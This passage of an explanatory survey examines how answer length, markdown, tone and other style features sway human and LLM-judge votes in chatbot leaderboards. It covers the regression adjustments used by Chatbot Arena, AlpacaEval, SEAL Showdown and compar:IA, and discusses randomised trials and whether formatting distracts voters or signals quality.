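and let the model finish its judgment. For three cues that lower scores, such as a note that reviewers disliked the answer, a positive $\alpha$ lowered the score of an unaltered answer much as the note itself would. A negative $\alpha$ brought the score of an altered answer back close to the original. Random directions of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. Directions taken from a different cue had less than half the effect of the right one but several times that of a random one, so the cues seem to share part of their route to the score.

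This experiment shows that moving along the direction is enough to change a score, but not what the direction represents. It could encode the wording of the cue or a conclusion that the judge draws from the cue, such as that the answer is unreliable. Xu and colleagues also don't claim that cues affect the score only through this direction.

A simple linear model used the directions to predict when an added cue would lower Llama-3.1-8B's score by at least one point. On three sets of questions not used in training, its AUC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. A developer could use these predictions to send doubtful cases to a second judge, but only with access to the first judge's internal activity.

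## Adding style features to a ranking regression

Often the votes have already been collected, so it is too late to rewrite the answers that voters compared. An analyst can still count the words and headings in each answer and check whether answers with more of them won more often than expected from the strength of the models.

The best-known version of this method comes from *Does style matter?* (2024), the LMSYS post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang that contrasted a terse, accurate model with a wordy, less accurate one. At the time, the research group LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena.

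### The style-control formula

The ordinary leaderboard is a Bradley–Terry regression. For battle $i$, let $X_i$ be a list with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the left answer wins and 0 if it loses. If $\beta$ holds the models' strengths, then $X_i^\top\beta$ is the left model's lead over the right one. Style control adds a second list, $Z_i$, with the differences in style between the two answers, and a style coefficient for each difference:

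$$\hat\beta,\hat\gamma=\arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta+Z_i^\top\gamma),\,Y_i\big).$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a lead into a win probability, and the loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. Without the term $Z_i^\top\gamma$, this is the ordinary ranking regression. In practice, LMSYS weights the battles because some models appear more often than others.

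The regression estimates both sets of numbers together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by $\hat\beta$ alone. In August 2024, $Z_i$ had four entries: length in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and list items. Each entry has the form

$$\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right),$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the token counts, or the counts of headers and so on, in answers A and B.

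Dividing the difference between two answers' counts by their sum makes it proportional. A gap of 20 tokens becomes 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. This works less well for markdown. One header against none and ten headers against none both give a ratio of 1, so the regression can't distinguish a single title from a heavily divided answer.

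LMSYS does not define the outer "normalize". The usual choice is to divide by the standard deviation across battles, which makes coefficients for different features comparable. The published coefficients therefore apply to normalised units, not the raw ratios of 0.02 and 0.33.

To see what the style term does, suppose model A is slightly stronger than model B, with a lead of 0.10. Without a style term, A's chance of winning is $\sigma(0.10)$, or 52.5%. Now suppose A writes 200 tokens and B writes 400, a ratio of −0.33, and that the standard deviation of this ratio is 0.3 (an invented figure). The difference is then −1.11 units. LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249, so A's chance of winning becomes

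$$\sigma(0.10-1.11\times0.249)=\sigma(-0.177)\approx 45.6\%.$$

If A's answers were always half as long as B's, A would lose most of their battles but still rank above B on the style-controlled leaderboard.

### Where the coefficient comes from

It may seem that the length coefficient simply records that wordy models win more often. But every model already has its own strength in the regression, which can account for any advantage that the model has in all its battles. Suppose each model $m$ had a fixed style $c_m$, so that the difference in every battle was exactly $c_A-c_B$. Writing $c$ for the list of these styles, the prediction would be

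$$X_i^\top\beta+\gamma X_i^\top c=X_i^\top(\beta+\gamma c).$$

Any value of $\gamma$ would then fit the votes equally well, as long as the strengths shifted to compensate. We could not tell from the votes whether a wordy model won because its responses were long or because it was better.

The estimate depends on differences in style from one battle to the next. Suppose A and B meet many times. In half of the battles A's answer is one unit longer than B's, and A wins 58.6% of them. In the other half it is one unit shorter, and A wins 46.3%. The log-odds are 0.349 and −0.149. The length coefficient is half the difference between them, 0.249, and A's lead at equal length is their average, 0.10. The same arithmetic separates a judge's preference from its position bias when the judge sees a pair in both orders. In that case an experimenter sets the order, but nobody assigns the lengths of Arena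 answers, so A's answers may be longer on the questions where they also have more substance.

This also explains why scores change when the regression includes style terms. Without them, the estimated strength of a model that usually writes more than its opponents includes the benefit of length. If its answers are half a unit longer on average, that benefit is about 0.5 × 0.249, or 0.12. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so style control would lower the model's score by about 22 points.

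### What changed on the leaderboard

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with markdown alone and with length alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had the largest effect. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer would win 56.2% of the time, while an answer with one unit more of list items would win only 50.8%.

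The three markdown coefficients add up to 0.211 when the regression leaves out length and 0.074 when it includes it. Long answers tend to contain more markup, so the markdown counts partly stand in for length when it is left out. Length hardly stands in for markdown, since adding the markdown counts lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249.

Before the adjustment, five models shared sixth place in the overall ranking. Style control spread them out:

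| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were small, cheap models, and their high rankings had puzzled many observers. LMSYS also describes Llama-3.1-405B as rising substantially. With all four controls, it stayed sixth in the overall ranking but moved ahead of three models it had been tied with. On hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

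The style feature with the largest coefficient does not always change a model's rank the most. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to eighth when it controlled for markdown alone. How far a model moves depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from that of its opponents, so a model that uses very little markdown can gain a lot from a markdown control even if the coefficient is small. Part of the rise under markdown control may still be due to length, because the markdown counts were acting as a proxy for it.

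### Tone and emoji

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the regression in April 2025 with a count of emoji and five categories of tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the tone, with instructions to classify the chatbot's manner and ignore both the user's messages and how cheerful or grim the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, and "very negative" covered anger and sarcasm. They fitted the regression with and without length and formatting:

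| Feature | With length and markdown | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Since every response has exactly one tone, the tone coefficients can only be interpreted relative to each other. The gap between very positive and neutral is 0.088 when the regression omits length and markdown and 0.054 when it includes them, so those features account for more than a third of the apparent advantage of enthusiasm. The remaining gap is small compared with the effect of length. The coefficient for emoji is slightly negative and close to zero, which doesn't support the idea that they win votes by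 themselves. But emoji probably appear mostly in cheerful answers, so the tone coefficients may already include any effect they have.

The raw win rates suggest a larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers, so a strong model with a cheerful manner would raise them even if no voter cared about cheerfulness. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because of the prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them and preferred an answer that complied fully.

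With all the controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. These changes are relative to the ranking with no controls, so length and markdown account for some of them.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. A model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Developers soon found that they could raise the win rate by making their models write longer answers.

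Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the predicted probability that the model wins is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,g_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

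The first term is the difference in general strength. In the length term, "std" is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh flattens large gaps, so going from very long to extremely long adds little. The last term allows for the difficulty $g_x$ of each instruction, since the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks. It makes the other estimates more precise but doesn't correct for style.

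To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the predictions over all the instructions:

$$\text{win rate}^{\text{LC}}=100\times\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,g_x\big)\big].$$

Adjusting for length raised the win rate of an older GPT-4, whose answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, from 23.6% to 38.1%. It lowered the win rate of a version of Mistral whose answers were 28% longer from 34.9% to 30.0%. After the adjustment, the baseline still scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 30% into 70%. Dividing each score by length would not preserve these properties.

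AlpacaEval's design differs from Arena's in two main ways. Its length measure depends on the absolute gap, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same whether the answers are short or long. It also gives each model its own length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, whereas all the models on Arena share one. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models together, and then fit each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the scores already published.

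A developer can exploit separate coefficients by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except for the ones that are much better than usual and about as long as the baseline's. The model then loses badly whenever its answers are short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at a length difference of zero. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, so that the regression would explain poor results by the model's strength first and by length only afterwards. This lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A shared coefficient like Arena's should be harder to exploit, because one model's answers have little effect on it.

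#### What the correlation with Arena validates

Dubois and colleagues compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models that appeared on both. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is moderate ($p = 0.07$). Assuming no ties, the root-mean-square gap between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. Two simpler length corrections reached correlations of 0.95 and 0.96.

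The higher correlation supports using the adjusted benchmark as an inexpensive way to predict a model's place on Arena. It doesn't show that the length term measures the effect of length, or that the adjusted ranking reflects substance alone. The Arena ranking used here had no style control, and LMSYS later found that Arena voters also favoured longer answers. A benchmark that removed all length preference should, if anything, differ somewhat from a ranking that still included it.

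The agreement may have improved because the GPT-4 judge rewarded length more than the voters did, so removing its preference brought the two closer. Some developers may also have tuned their models to AlpacaEval, gaining wins there that didn't carry over to Arena. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Dubois and colleagues regard as consistent with the second explanation. Both may well have contributed, since tuning for length raises a model's win rate only if the judge rewards length.

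A more direct test was to ask the same model for concise or detailed answers and see how far its score moved:

| Model | Ordinary win rate: concise, standard, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores spanned 41.4 points before the correction and 9.7 after it. For Mixtral, the difference almost disappeared. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points by writing in more detail, but that isn't necessarily a fault in the method. The instruction asked for as much detail as possible, which may have made some answers better. A correction that made every score identical could therefore have removed a real difference in content.

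### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) applies style control to votes that people cast during ordinary conversations. Scale, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, runs a chat application with many models. It occasionally offers users a comparison between the model they are talking to and a hidden opponent. Users can prefer either answer, or call both good or both bad, and a tie counts as half a win in the regression.

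The regression starts with a constant and an indicator for the model that was already in the conversation, because that model might have an advantage. Scale then adds the differences between the answers in number of tokens, number of markdown elements and loading time. The application renders markdown, so users see bullets and bold type.

Before any adjustment, the left answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties. In the regression, users favoured longer answers, richer formatting and, more surprisingly, slower loading. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but notes that something unmeasured could be responsible. This would be easy to test, since the application could delay answers at random without changing their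 text.

These are the ranks with each control alone and with all three together:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

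The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained from the markdown control because, through the interface that Scale used, it often returned text without markdown, which users disliked. This is a strong case for adjusting for markdown, since o3 might have produced well-formatted answers in another application.

Loading time is harder to interpret. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model slower, but it may also improve the answer. Controlling for loading time could therefore remove some of the benefit of reasoning, as well as any reward evaluators give for the wait itself.

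### Arena's style control in 2026

Arena still uses the method. Its *FAQ* says that one reason for ranking models with Bradley–Terry is that style-control features are easy to add. When Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, four of the ten arenas (text, vision, search and documents) had versions both with and without style control. The other six, which cover web development and the creation or editing of images and video, had a single version. Counting tokens and list items would make little sense for most of those six.

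The company, which called itself LMArena for a time, published the code behind its rankings, including the extension for style, as a free Python package. It also released 140,000 conversations with votes and the token and markdown counts for each (LMArena, 2025), so outsiders can refit the regression or add their own features. The style coefficients in its recent data had stayed fairly stable. The counts supplied for style control did not include emoji or tone, which suggests that the sentiment extension had not become part of the standard adjustment.

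Style coefficients that are stable on one leaderboard may not apply to another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. The log covers changes in method since July 2025 and lists no change to the style features up to late October 2026.

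Arena did change other parts of the regression. In July 2025, it announced an improved version of its weighting, which gives less weight to more common kinds of battle so that new or retired models with few votes count fairly. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the ranking.

Arena had been turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May 2026 it began to count the votes from these battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, as it had done for length and markdown. The second bias resembles a pattern LMArena found in the 2025 data. Gemini models won less often later in a conversation, but the decline from the first vote to the second was smaller when the previous winning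 answer had also come from a Gemini model.

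## Why a style coefficient is not the effect of a rewrite

A rewrite changes the use of bold in a single answer, while a style coefficient comes from comparing different answers, usually from different models, and those answers may also differ in length, accuracy and much else.

Compar:IA is a comparison site run by the French government. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models, continue the conversation if they like, and vote before they learn the models' names. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 (*compar:IA*, 2026). In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,293 of the site's votes on French conversations in which the user had picked a winner. Their regressions cover 116 models.

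They counted only the text a user could have seen when voting, because in 11.2% of the conversations the user continued after the vote, and those later replies could not have influenced it. They then fitted the same kind of regression as Chatbot Arena, but with raw differences in counts instead of ratios, so the two sets of coefficients are not directly comparable.

### Several coefficients for the same feature

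The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in each feature raises the odds of winning. All the figures control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
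| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

"Language" here means readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure. For two equally strong models, the three figures for bold correspond to win rates of 55.9%, 54.3% and 52.6%. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes, which doesn't explain the drop, because bold was at 20.4% on that same set before Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language.

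As on Chatbot Arena, the figures fall because formatting and length tend to occur together. Suppose the differences in bold and headers have a correlation of $\rho$, and one standard deviation of each adds $\gamma_{\text{bold}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{headers}}$ to the log-odds of winning. A regression that leaves out headers then gives bold a coefficient of roughly

$$\hat\gamma_{\text{bold}}\approx\gamma_{\text{bold}}+\rho\,\gamma_{\text{headers}}.$$

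This is exact for a linear regression and a good approximation for a logistic one when the effects are small. If bold and headers had a correlation of 0.7 and true coefficients of 0.15 and 0.10, the estimated coefficient for bold would be 0.22 without headers in the regression and 0.15 with them. Treating the figures in the "alone" column as separate effects would therefore count the same votes several times. It would give an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five features 107% higher odds, compared with 44% in the joint formatting model.

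Each of the three figures describes a different comparison, so none of them is "the effect of bold". The 27.0% is for answers with more bold and whatever usually comes with it, the 19.0% is for answers with more bold but equal amounts of other formatting, and the 11.0% is for answers that also match in length and language. The last comparison is closest to a rewrite in what it holds constant, but controlling for another measured feature could change the figure again.

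More votes would not solve this. The 95% interval for bold runs from 16.0% to 22.4% in the formatting model and from 8.8% to 13.6% in the full model, so the two don't overlap. Each interval accounts for sampling error in the votes, given one list of features, but not for uncertainty about which features belong on the list.

With fewer votes, the regression can also divide the credit differently from one sample to the next. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, and people then compared the assistants in blind battles. The agents received the votes on their own models, trained them further, and entered them in a second round. Both rounds used Chatbot Arena's four style features:

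| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum | 0.679 | 0.726 |

Between the two rounds, the coefficient for bold fell from a clear advantage to about zero, while the coefficient for length more than doubled. Yet an answer one unit ahead on all four features gained about 0.7 in both rounds. The votes gave a fairly good estimate of the four features' combined value but a poor estimate of each feature's share. The changes in the bold and length coefficients are each about 1.7 standard errors, so they could be due to chance, and the models had also changed between rounds.

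Even the ranking of style features depends on how the analyst measures them. On Chatbot Arena, length had a far larger coefficient than bold text. In the full French model, bold text is slightly ahead of length, at 11.0% to 8.3%. Raw differences ignore how long the answers are overall, which seems to matter to voters. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes by answer length, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among the longer ones.

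One measure of vocabulary, the moving-average type-token ratio, hardly overlaps with length. It is the share of different words in a sliding window of 50 words, averaged over the answer. An increase of one standard deviation is associated with 16.8% higher odds, and the figure stays between 11.7% and 16.8% when variety is measured in other ways. That stability doesn't show that a rewrite would have the same effect, because varied vocabulary may be a sign of specific, technical content, which a rewriter who only swapped in synonyms would not add.

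### Quality that nobody measured

Li and colleagues gave the standard example when they introduced style control. A model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right, but the regression has a variable for length and none for correctness.

The formula for omitted headers applies here as well. Let $\kappa$ be the value of one unit of quality in log-odds, and let $\delta$ be the amount of extra quality that usually accompanies one unit of extra length in answers by the same model. If the regression includes no measure of quality, then

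$$\hat\gamma_{\text{length}}\approx\gamma_{\text{length}}+\delta\kappa.$$

Suppose voters don't care about length, so $\gamma_{\text{length}}=0$, but each unit of length comes with a quarter of a unit of quality and $\kappa=1$. The coefficient would be 0.25, almost exactly the value Chatbot Arena published. Padding an answer would gain nothing, yet style control would subtract about 43 Elo points from a model whose answers ran one unit longer than its opponents' because they showed their working. If models instead write longer answers to questions they get wrong, $\delta$ is negative and the coefficient understates the effect of length on votes.

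A case from Huang and colleagues suggests that length does add something of value. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave answers with a median of 61 tokens in the first round and 508 in the second. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below. If the length term had captured everything the extra words contributed, lengthening alone would not have raised this rating. The second round of training may have improved the model in other ways, but a 61-token answer must often leave out things the user wanted. A linear adjustment for length can't make up for these omissions, so they lower the model's rating.

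Citations raise the same problem. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Answers with more supported claims tended to win more often (coefficient 0.29), but so did answers with more claims whose citations were irrelevant (0.27). They conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users. But answers with many cited claims may also cover more ground, and voters may have liked the coverage without checking any links. They call their analysis purely correlational, and it can't distinguish between these explanations.

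### Different models and different questions

If strong models use more bold than weak ones, bold will predict wins even among voters who never notice it. In the French data, a model's average use of bold, lists and headers correlates at 0.60 with its unadjusted rating. Bold goes with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the full regression omits terms for the models, and 11.0% higher odds when it includes them. For average sentence length, including those terms reduces the figure from 23.7% to 2.3%, so almost all of that association reflected which models write long sentences.

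A term for each model controls only for qualities that stay constant across tasks, but a model may be excellent at advice and poor at translation. If it also uses more bold than its rivals when giving advice, it will win more often in the battles where it has more bold, and the bold coefficient will include part of the effect of its better advice.

The coefficient also depends on what people ask. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening questions by task with unvalidated keyword rules. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds for advice and 11.8% lower odds for translation, though the translation figure could easily be due to chance. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds in coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks, which helps explain why they seem to have almost no effect overall. In the search votes, the coefficient for length was 0.334 for all questions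 but 0.156 for simple factual ones. An arena whose visitors asked mostly simple factual questions would publish a smaller "effect of length", even if their tastes stayed the same.

### Does adjustment improve the ranking?

Adjustment changes the ranking. With all the controls, 36 of the 116 models in the French data moved by ten places or more. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, dropped 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live site adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, switching on that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first, an even larger rise.

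A ranking with GPT-5.3 at the top may look more believable, but that judgment relies on prior expectations. The adjustment also left some odd orderings unchanged, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro ranking below the older and less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A better check compares the rankings with tests that don't involve votes. Zilinskas and colleagues matched the arena's models with published results on seven benchmarks and computed rank correlations, where 1 means the same order:

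| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Unadjusted | Formatting control | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
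| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but every 95% interval for the change includes zero. The benchmarks test overlapping sets of models on related skills, so the seven falls are weaker evidence than seven independent falls would be. The matched models also exclude some of the models that moved furthest. GPT-5.3, for example, has no match in the Epoch index, the broadest of the seven.

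There is no sign that adjustment brings the ranking closer to capability, and there is a weak hint that it moves the ranking further away. Even if it does, that wouldn't show that voters judge formatting on its merits. If more capable models format more, formatting is a clue to capability, and adjusting for it can weaken the match with benchmarks even if the formatting itself misled voters. Formatting control slightly raised the correlation with each of four versions of Chatbot Arena's ranking, by 0.008 to 0.072, but the intervals again include zero.

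Huang and colleagues also found almost no difference across their ten models, where the correlation between first-round ratings and benchmark progress was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. But style control did change the comparison between their two leading models. The reference model, NVIDIA's own assistant built from the same base model that the agents had used, was 93 points ahead of the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra in the second round. In a final set of direct comparisons, it won 39 of their 65 battles and lost 18. With style control, the two models were level.

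If the adjustment removes only presentation, the two models should be about equally capable. But in the first round, where style control had also put the two level, the Astra-trained assistant had closed a median of 76% of the benchmark gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant. Style control may therefore have erased part of a real difference in ability, although benchmarks don't measure the same things that voters value.

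Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the unadjusted and style-adjusted rankings side by side. The difference between a model's two ranks shows how much its place depends on the adjustment, without implying that either rank is the true one.

### Votes after longer conversations

About 11% of the French votes came after two or more questions from the user, and bold predicted these votes much less well:

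| Feature | Votes after one question | Votes after several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

These figures come from the model with formatting features only. With length and language included, bold still falls, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

Formatting may predict later votes less well because different users cast them, rather than because people look past formatting as they get to know the two models. Users decided for themselves when to stop. Suppose half of them choose the answer with more bold and vote at once, while the other half ignore bold and ask a follow-up question. Bold would predict the early votes and not the later ones, although nobody's response to it had changed. Users may also continue because the question is hard or the first answers disappointed them. Letting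 the effect of formatting vary by subject left the pattern almost unchanged, so subject matter is an unlikely explanation, but the release has no data on users' goals.

The way bold is counted may also contribute. The counts cover every answer up to the vote, so a gap of 20 bold phrases is proportionally smaller in a long conversation. If voters respond to proportions, that alone would shrink the figure for bold. This is probably not the whole explanation, because length is also totaled across answers and its figure fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a change that was not statistically significant.

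### A randomised trial in a live arena

An arena could measure the effect of bold directly by flipping a coin for each answer to decide whether to show it as written or with the bold removed. In half of all battles, exactly one of the two answers would keep its bold. Since the coin decides which one, the better answer is as likely to keep its bold as to lose it. The effect of bold is then the difference between 50% and the share of these battles won by the answer that kept it, with no need to control for other features of the answers.

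Removing bold from answers that already use it would measure the effect on the treated, meaning the effect of bold on those answers. Measuring its effect on plain answers would require a second arm that adds bold, and a person or program would have to choose which words to emphasise.

By the usual sample-size formula, detecting an 11% increase in the odds would require about 2,900 battles in which only one answer keeps its bold, or 5,800 in all. The French site has averaged roughly 6,500 decisive votes a month since its launch in October 2024, so this would take about a month. Distinguishing an effect of 11% from one of 19% would take about two months. These figures are rough because removing all the bold from an answer is not the same as a difference of one standard deviation in bold.

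An arena could then use the measured value in its ranking regression instead of a coefficient estimated from the votes. The adjustment would subtract the effect of bold text alone and leave any quality that accompanies it in the model's score.

Li and colleagues said in August 2024 that they looked forward to randomised trials of length and markdown, and Zilinskas and colleagues also call for them. No arena appears to have published one. The closest is a trial of citation style. When Arena opened its section for models that search the web in March 2025, it randomly displayed each model's citations in either the provider's own style or a standard one, partly to stop voters from recognising the models.

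The standard style, which was assigned at random, had a coefficient of 0.044 in about 7,000 battles, just large enough to be statistically significant. On the log-odds scale, that is a win rate of 51.1% between equally strong models. The ranking barely changed, and Miroyan and colleagues found no significant effect in the larger dataset of about 12,000 votes. The number of citations, which was not randomised, had a coefficient of 0.234 in the smaller dataset, but the two features are too different to compare directly.

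The research institute Ai2 runs SciArena, a site for comparing answers about scientific literature. It converts every answer to plain text with a single citation style before anyone votes. This keeps Markdown from influencing the votes, but it also prevents Ai2 from measuring the effect Markdown would have had. Ai2 could measure that effect with a randomized trial that shows some users the original formatting.

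Zilinskas and colleagues predict that removing visual cues such as bold at random will change votes more after one question than after several. But bold might affect whether a user votes at once or continues, so comparing early and late voters would bring back self-selection. To test the prediction, the site would also have to decide at random when to ask for the vote.

Bold and header symbols would be easiest to randomise, because a script can remove them. An arena that randomised lists or length would need a rewriter and would have to check each pair while a voter waited for a reply.

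## Whether presentation is a distraction or evidence of quality

A randomised trial could measure how much bold text changes votes, but it could not determine whether bold text should change them. People who build and study evaluations hold three views on that question.

Some regard presentation as a nuisance to remove. Dubois and colleagues built length-controlled AlpacaEval on this view. They call length an "undesirable mediator" because a model affects the judge's verdict partly through the length of its answers, and they want to remove that effect. Others count presentation as part of quality, since a clear structure helps the reader. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and by that standard an answer deserves the votes it wins through its layout. A third view treats presentation as a clue to quality. Someone who can't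 follow a proof may reasonably trust the tidier of two if tidy proofs have usually been right.

### Four routes from headings to votes

If answers with headings win more often than answers without them, those who see presentation as a distraction and those who see it as evidence of quality would explain the result by different causal paths. Headings can also predict votes without affecting them.

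| Role of headings | Causal path | Effect of deleting the headings | Suitable adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of quality | Ability → headings; ability → correctness → vote | None | Measure correctness and leave headings alone |
| Cause of usefulness | Headings → understanding → vote | Fewer votes, worse understanding | None, if the aim is to measure usefulness |
| Mere sway | Headings → vote | Fewer votes, same understanding | Show every answer in one format, or subtract the effect that a rewriting experiment finds |
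| Clue | Headings → belief about correctness → vote | Fewer votes from people who can't check | Check correctness directly, or keep the clue while it remains accurate |

A style coefficient can mix all four. Suppose one extra unit of headings is associated with a 0.10 gain in log-odds, of which 0.04 is a by-product of quality, 0.03 comes from usefulness, 0.02 is sway and 0.01 is use of the clue. Style control subtracts the full 0.10. A rewriting experiment would exclude the by-product and find 0.06. To rank models by usefulness, an arena should subtract at most the 0.03 that comes from sway and use of the clue, but neither method gives that figure. Estimating it requires measuring what readers understood as well as how they voted.

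The adjusted rankings can't show whether formatting is a distraction or evidence of quality either. In *What Wins a Vote?*, the change in a model's rating after style control correlates at −0.98 with how heavily the model formats its answers. The adjustment therefore works as intended, but the correlation would be just as strong if the formatting had been a sign of quality.

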